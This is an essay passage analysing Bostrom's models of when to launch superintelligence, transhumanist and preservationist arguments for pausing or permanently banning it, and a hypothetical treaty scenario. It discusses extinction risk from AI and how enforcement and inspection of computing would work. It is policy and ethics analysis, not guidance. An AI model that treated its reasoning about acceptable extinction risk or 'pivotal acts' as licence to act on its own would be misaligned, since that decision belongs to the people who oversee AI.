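In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because they will all die anyway if nobody builds it. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 more years if they survived its launch. Compared with never launching, launching now raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

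A critic objected that this reasoning would let 97% of humanity die so that the other 3% could live longer. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. His later models add the option of waiting while the risk falls. In the simplest of these, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years. Long delays make sense mainly when the risk is very high and safety improves steadily but slowly.

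These results are quite sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 years left. But 2.5% of 8 billion is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 170,000 a day (about 62 million a year) in his introduction. Most people die late in life, so his constant rate greatly overstates how many would die during a short delay. With a death rate of 0.8%, the eight-month delay becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less after allowing for ageing. The result then supports a long halt, which it had seemed to rule out.

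Caring less about the distant future, or caring less about each extra century than about the next few decades, usually lengthens the best delay. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, the best delay is shorter. Bostrom suggests that if treatments were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, it might be best to wait fifty years, because most people now alive could expect to survive that long. Transhumanists who favour a halt therefore have a strong reason to put life extension early in their programme.

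Bostrom's advice to developers is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, since researchers could study the real system and use its abilities.

MIRI would stop much earlier, because it doubts that anyone could safely study such a system. Bostrom's pause also comes when rivals are closest to building their own, and he admits that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. A longer pause at that stage would need an agreement between governments or a way for the leader to hold everyone else back.

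Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could do harm. It could drive research into secret or military projects, or let chips and algorithms improve until progress resumed in one dangerous leap. It could also become permanent without anyone deciding this. Each time the launch date arrived, leaders might say "not today", especially if they were neither old nor ill. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, except where one dominant actor or international body controlled the timing. MIRI's treaty would create such a body, so its supporters need to say in advance what would end the halt.

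### Counting future generations

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that Bostrom had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of all future people, but that this work "might never get done". His formula gives a rough answer. If future generations count as much as people now alive, individual deaths during the delay matter very little compared with humanity's survival, so one can replace the death rate with the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. The table does this for a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year.

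| Whose interests count | Yearly loss from waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.8% | About 11 years |
| All future people, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.1% | About 29 years |
| All future people, if there are no other dangers | One billionth, as in the example with galaxies | About 160 years |

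The 0.1% figure is invented. Even the last delay is far shorter than ten million years, because after 160 years of steady progress there would be almost no risk left to remove. If safety work stopped making progress, waiting would be pointless on any of these views.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, so better safety techniques might simply persuade them to launch sooner. This is a problem for any plan that leaves the timing to a few powerful people, since they could sincerely believe they were acting sensibly.

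Some transhumanists reject any pause. Max More, a founder of extropianism, opposed the pause on training large models that many AI researchers called for in 2023. One reader of Bostrom's paper went further than Bostrom, arguing that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. This position makes sense for someone who thinks the risk from AI is small. If the risk is 1% and only people now alive count, even eliminating it would justify a delay of at most about 15 months.

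In issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) summed up Bostrom's argument as a reason to "go for it", though he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which stands to gain if people accept that conclusion. His summary is also stronger than Bostrom's paper, which says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read the paper much as Clark did and called such accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, older than most people, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than average. But he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

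## What would those who want to keep humanity as it is do?

Häggström objects to AI because it may kill him. Other people would refuse superintelligence even if it killed nobody. Their critics often call them Luddites, though the original Luddites had a narrower complaint.

On 11 March 1811, British troops broke up a crowd in Nottingham that was demanding more work and better wages. That night, angry workers smashed textile machines in a nearby village, and similar attacks continued in parts of England until 1816. Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* explains that many of the attackers were skilled machine operators, and that the knitting frame they often broke was a design more than 200 years old. They attacked manufacturers who used machines to get round standard labour practices, and wanted the machines run by properly trained, decently paid workers.

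They had few legal ways to ask for this. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, Parliament had repealed many laws on wages and apprenticeships and, in 1799, banned trade unions. Breaking machines was a way to pressure employers who didn't have to negotiate. Parliament responded by making it a capital crime.

The word "Luddite" later changed its meaning. In 1829, the essayist Thomas Carlyle worried that people were becoming mechanical "in head and in heart", and over time admirers with similar worries came to portray the Luddites as defenders of life before technology. Opponents used the same picture as an insult. An article from the Rochester Institute of Technology argues that this picture suited elites who wanted to develop technology without anyone questioning them. In 1959, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites"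 because they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, in a passage republished as *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2014).

Some critics of AI are closer to the original Luddites. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* objects mainly to the people who own the technology and what they want it for. Unlike a preservationist's objection, this one would lose much of its force if somebody else owned the technology.

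### Where to stop

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for giving up dangerous research in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies would develop these technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the ideas. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed defending the biosphere with a kind of immune system, but Joy pointed out that it might attack the biosphere itself, a weakness similar to one in Critch's AI immune system.

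That left what Joy called relinquishment, which means limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. An international ban followed in 1972. He admitted that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and reduce people's privacy. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme for almost two decades.

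Max More answered for the transhumanists in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought the chance of a worldwide agreement was practically zero, and that a partial one would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everyone else. He also described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time, which the same technologies might end. He wrote that relinquishment wouldn't necessarily be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate. Yudkowsky shares More's hopes about ageing but puts survival first, so he can support a halt that More rejects.

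In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben draws the line elsewhere, accepting gene therapy for people who are ill but opposing changes to the genes of future children. He thinks people in rich countries already have enough, and that parents would end up in an arms race, with each year's improvements making last year's children obsolete. He also argues that a runner whose parents had engineered her for endurance could never be sure that the achievement was hers. Transhumanists can reply that people in 1800, most of whom died before 50, might also have said they had enough. That is a good answer to the claim that people already have enough, but it doesn't address the arms race, since parents could all pay for upgrades that leave no child ahead.

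Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, defends human nature itself. He thinks knowing that we will die makes life serious, and that widespread revulsion at something like human cloning can express wisdom people can't put into words. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more concerned with equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights rest on an essential quality all humans share, and that people who had engineered themselves beyond it might claim more rights than the rest. Bostrom has replied that societies already give equal rights to people of very different abilities and could do the same for posthumans. They could, but no group of citizens today is capable enough to safely ignore everyone else, as posthumans might be.

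Religious critics usually start from the belief that human beings didn't make themselves. In January 2025, the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* described AI as a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it, and warned against making it a substitute for God. Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his 2026 World Communications Day message, which is about preserving human voices and faces. Neither document calls for a ban. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, rejects far more of modern technology in *Against the Machine* (2025) and would rebuild life around past, people, place and prayer. In American politics, the Republican senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism as un-American at a conservative conference in September 2025. A year later Bernie Sanders, on the left, presented his bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

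In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer and transhumanist Ćirković (2026) claims that the kind of resistance Kass and Fukuyama offered is mostly over. Ćirković sees the newer hostility as coming from a different worldview, part of which regards humanity as a disaster for the planet. The statements from Rome and Washington suggest that the older resistance is doing well. The people who made them want humanity to continue, so they shouldn't be confused with those who would welcome its disappearance.

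### Jonas: nobody may gamble with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave preservationists perhaps their deepest argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older moral theories dealt mainly with what people do to their neighbours because nobody could do much to the distant future. Technology now lets one generation end humanity or change what a human being is, and responsibility grows with power. His model was a newborn baby, whose helplessness creates a duty for whoever can care for it, without any contract or exchange. From this he concluded that our first duty is to make sure there will always be people capable of responsibility, and he held that our actions must be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

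Jonas holds that people may risk their own lives, but nobody may risk the existence or essence of humanity, however large the possible benefit. Because no one can reliably forecast the effects of powerful technologies, he thinks a serious prediction of disaster should count for more than an equally serious prediction of benefit. He would therefore reject the premise of Bostrom's calculations, that some risk of extinction is acceptable in exchange for longer lives.

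A transhumanist can use the same rule to argue against a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a ban is also a gamble. Without superintelligence, people would remain exposed to asteroids, supervolcanoes and engineered diseases. But Toby Ord puts the natural risk of extinction at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of lasting almost 700,000 years, so natural dangers are no reason to hurry. The dangers people create are much greater, but governments can reduce many of them without superintelligence.

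Transhumanists can make a better argument from the word "genuine". Jonas wants to preserve beings who can take responsibility, and enhanced people might be better at taking it. Ćirković adds that new forms of life needn't wipe out older ones. Bacteria flourished after complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. These examples show that replacement isn't inevitable, but they leave out the closest comparison, which is with other human species. Several shared the Earth with ours about 100,000 years ago, and all of them are now extinct, though some of their DNA survives in us.

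### Habermas: children whom somebody designed

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considers parents who choose a child's genes to fit their own idea of a good life. Children can argue with their upbringing and reject much of it as adults, but they can't reject their genes in the same way. A woman whose parents edited her for musical talent may hate music, yet she will know that their plan for her is part of her body. Habermas thinks this could prevent her from seeing herself as the sole author of her life. It could also prevent her from seeing her parents as equals, because she could never have designed them as they designed her. He would still let parents prevent serious disease, because they can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

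The best reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and a person whose genes were set by chance is no freer than one whose parents chose them. The effects of upbringing can be irreversible too, since a child who hears no language in the early years may never fully learn one. Better health or memory would also leave the child with more possible lives to choose from.

This works for general abilities, but not when parents want their child to be a violinist. It also doesn't remove the difference between luck and intention, which people care about in other cases, such as whether they lost a job because the factory burned down or because the owner wanted them gone. But Habermas's argument covers only changes to children, so it isn't a reason to stop adults from enhancing themselves or to ban an AI that doesn't alter human genes.

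### Cohen, and a test for bias

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something of greater value could replace them. People who love an old language or craft, for example, seldom claim it is the best possible one. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, one reason he gives is personal value, which a thing has because of its relationship to someone, and another is particular value, which it has as the particular thing it is. He also thought people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything. Parents wouldn't exchange their child for a cleverer and happier one, and they aren't making a mistake. If humanity and its ways of life are valuable in this way, the prospect of a better successor isn't a reason to give them up.

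Transhumanists suspect that much of this is status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. In *Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord propose a way to check. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even by a medically safe method, we can ask them whether *lowering* it would be good. Most people will say no, so they must believe that present intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Very few values of any quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if our level of intelligence were one, and people who believe it is should explain why.

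They might explain it in several ways:

- **Evolution may have found the best value.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. It is less plausible for intelligence, because larger brains used to cost scarce food and make birth more dangerous, and because evolution favours having descendants, not living well.
- **Changing may cost too much.** The United States keeps its old units of measurement although few people doubt that metric ones are better. But Bostrom and Ord point out that a society would pay the cost of adjusting to cleverer people once and keep the benefits permanently.
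- **The change may be too risky.** They answer that surprises can also be good, and that a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans couldn't have foreseen music or literature.

The point about risk deserves more weight than they give it. Let a change have a probability *p* of bringing a gain *G*, and otherwise bring a loss *L*. It is worth making when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

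If the possible loss is three times the gain, *p* must be above 75%. If people can try the change on a small scale and undo it, cutting the possible loss to three tenths of the gain, *p* need only be above 23%. Risk is therefore a reason to prefer small, reversible steps. It counts heavily against launching superintelligence, which may be impossible to undo, but much less against a drug that wears off.

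The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof. The test is an objection to the claim that the present is best, so it doesn't apply to Cohen, who admits that something else would be better but wants to keep what exists anyway.

A transhumanist who judges actions by their results can also reply that a thing's history can be part of its value, as Sass (2021) suggests in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*. An old cathedral may then be worth more than a finer new one, so keeping it is the more valuable choice even without a special bias toward existing things. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, defends a version of conservatism based on how our actions affect the object itself. On that version, destroying something is a loss *to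 it* that a replacement can't make up for.

So it matters a great deal whether a change replaces people or alters them. An AI that took humanity's place would destroy something irreplaceable, however wonderful the AI was. But someone who chooses to live to 200 still exists, and is presumably glad of the extra years. Cohen's argument therefore supports banning replacement much more strongly than banning enhancement, although a way of life can also disappear if everyone individually chooses to leave it.

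### A pause or a permanent ban?

The campaign groups against AI disagree about how long AI development should stop. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them "under democratic control". Stop AI, a group from the San Francisco Bay Area whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants governments to "permanently ban" artificial superintelligence.

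People can support a permanent ban without being preservationists. Stop AI argues mainly that no experiment could ever prove that something smarter than people will remain safe. If somebody found such a proof, that argument would fail, and those who relied on it would have to decide whether they had other reasons for a ban. Preservationists would still have a reason, because they want to keep humanity as it is.

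Transhumanists and preservationists can both sign the same statement if it is worded carefully enough. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably and there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Transhumanists can sign in the hope that the public will eventually agree to superintelligence, while preservationists can sign because it may never do so.

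### Two visions of the same halt

Others saw this division coming. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing most of their bodies with machinery and moving into space, while those who preferred the old life kept the Earth. He added that the Earth might become a human zoo, managed so cleverly that its inhabitants never noticed. In 1973, the futurist FM-2030 called for an "up-wing" politics that would treat no limit on the human condition as permanent. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas sides with the opposing "down wing", which stresses humility and dependence on the rest of nature. The down wing isn't quite preservationist either, because it doesn't put humanity at the centre.

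*The Artilect War* (2005), by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, makes the darkest forecast. It predicts a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines he calls artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. De Garis expected the Terrans to strike first, before the machines existed, and billions of people to die. He didn't foresee that the argument over safety would mix up the two sides. MIRI's staff, for example, want such machines to be built eventually but want to stop anyone from building them for now.

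| | Transhumanists who want a halt | Preservationists |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the halt | To gain time to build superintelligence safely | To keep anyone from replacing or remaking humanity |
| Length | Years or decades | For good |
| Exit condition | Researchers solve alignment and can convince others that they have | None |
| Enhancement | Welcome, partly because it could produce better researchers | Medicine is acceptable, but inheritable or radical changes are not |
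| Who decides | Governments now, and perhaps enhanced researchers or a worldwide vote later | Today's voters, communities or religious traditions, on behalf of later generations too |
| Attitude to expert rule | Divided, from Yudkowsky's expert-led project to Hughes's democracy | Mostly hostile, though a ban needs expert inspectors |
| Worst outcome feared | Extinction, or a halt that never ends | Extinction, or a future in which people like us no longer matter |

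Individuals often hold a mixture of these views. McKibben, for example, would forbid designed children but has no quarrel with most medicine.

### One treaty, thirty years

Suppose most countries sign a treaty like MIRI's draft. Transhumanist governments have 35% of the votes in its assembly and preservationist ones 25%. The other 40% belong to cautious governments, which care about safety and have no settled opinion on human nature.

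When the treaty is signed, all three groups want the same inspections, so their disputes seem minor. Preservationists want to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, because they never expect to need them again. Transhumanists want to keep the factories and have the treaty fund alignment research, which preservationists regard as preparation for lifting the ban. The negotiators keep the factories under guard, fund the research and write that the ban will last until superintelligence is safe, without specifying who will judge whether it is.

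**Year 10.** A clinic shows that it can safely edit embryos to add about 15 IQ points. Transhumanists want to begin at once. Children born the next year could start serious research between years 31 and 36, and each year of delay pushes that back, so transhumanists think a ban on enhancement would lengthen the halt. Preservationists joined to stop machines from replacing humanity, and they now see people preparing to replace it themselves, more slowly. Cautious governments are split. Some think cleverer researchers would make everyone safer, while others expect them to invent algorithms that get round the treaty's limits on computing.

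The treaty doesn't mention embryos, so each country makes its own law on editing them. Parents in countries that forbid it soon worry about how their children will compete.

**Year 30.** The treaty's research council announces that it has solved alignment. Before the announcement, outside experts thought there was a 30% chance that the council's method was sound. They believe the council would approve a sound method 95% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. The chance that the method is sound is now

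(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 80%.

Half of the cautious governments find this good enough, and the other half want more tests. Transhumanists, who have watched people die of old age for thirty years, vote to go ahead. Preservationists would vote against it even at 100%.

The result depends on the treaty's rule for ending the halt, which few people noticed at the signing. If lifting the halt takes a two-thirds majority, the 55% in favour lose and the halt continues. If the treaty instead expires in year 30 unless two thirds vote to renew it, the same votes end the halt, because only 45% want renewal. If lifting the halt required the consensus of a council like the one in MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could keep it in place for ever.

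Each side would also have a reason not to be fully honest about the evidence. Safety is the only reason for signing that everyone shared, so preservationists could keep asking for more tests and transhumanists could accept too few. A treaty would make this harder if it treated safety and public support for superintelligence as separate conditions, as the 2025 statement does.

### Could both live side by side?

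Many transhumanists would let everyone choose whether to modify their bodies. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, describes their principle of morphological freedom as a right to modify one's body or to reject modification. He objects that talk of individual choice ignores the economic pressures on people's choices. If employers prefer enhanced workers, people who refuse enhancement may lose their livelihoods even if the law allows them to refuse.

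The Amish show that a community can refuse much of modern technology and thrive. They decide together which technologies to accept, and their North American population of around 400,000 doubles roughly every twenty years. But they depend on the restraint of a far more powerful society. In 1972, for instance, the US Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Unenhanced people would need similar restraint from enhanced neighbours, who might differ from them much more than other Americans differ from the Amish.

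Separate territories, as in Bernal's forecast, would reduce the competition, but preservationists would still depend on the side with the better technology, which could always change its mind about the border. An aligned AI could perhaps guard the border for both sides, but preservationists would then have to accept the kind of machine they wanted to prevent and trust it permanently.

A speed limit on enhancement might be easier to agree on. Scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, or about nine per generation. If enhancement went no faster than that, parents and children would still understand one another, and each generation could decide whether to continue. But scores would rise by about 90 points over ten generations, so the limit would slow the change without satisfying people who want humanity to stay the same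 for good.

Arrangements like these can satisfy people who want to remain as they are, but not those who, like Fukuyama, want a single humanity of roughly equal members, because they object to other people's choices. For the same reason, a transhumanist who only wants to change their own body has less to fight about than one who wants to settle the galaxy.

### How much power would "never" need?

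Preservationists often accuse people who plan pivotal acts of wanting to rule the world. A permanent prohibition would begin more gently, since governments could agree on it publicly and share enforcement, and no company would have to overpower anyone.

The ban would also be very demanding because it would never end. To have a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, it could have only about a 0.05% chance of breaking down each year, a tenth of what a 20-year halt could tolerate with the same odds. To last 1,000 years, it could have only about a 0.01% chance. No treaty has a record close to that. Even if governments suppressed research so thoroughly that the computing needed for a given ability fell by only 5% a year, a fixed limit on computing would be almost 170 times too loose after a century. Inspectors would end up watching ordinary computers, as a pivotal act's enforcers might, but they could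 never stop.

Ćirković asks whether a society that wanted to remain merely human would also have to ban the settlement of space. It probably would, at least beyond the reach of its inspectors, since a distant colony could build the technology the society had forbidden. The inspectors would also need to understand that technology well enough to recognise it. Even if the society distrusted experts, it would have to keep training a few of them in its most dangerous knowledge and hope that none of them used it.

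A ban on enhancement could be much milder than a ban on superintelligence. A thousand illegally edited children wouldn't end the world, as one hidden superintelligence might, so governments could license clinics, punish the worst offenders and tolerate some cheating. In 2002, three legal scholars proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable alterations. Such a treaty could prevent most of both without a world police force, and pressure on it would grow only if the edited children did conspicuously well.

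Preservationists could enforce a ban on superintelligence with less surveillance if they gave up more technology. If governments closed every factory that makes advanced chips and let the existing chips wear out, inspectors could mostly look for new factories and leave people's computers alone. Science, medicine and much else that depends on cheap computing would advance more slowly. Joy hoped to give up only the technologies that are too dangerous, but a society that wanted both a permanent ban and privacy would probably have to give up many harmless ones too.
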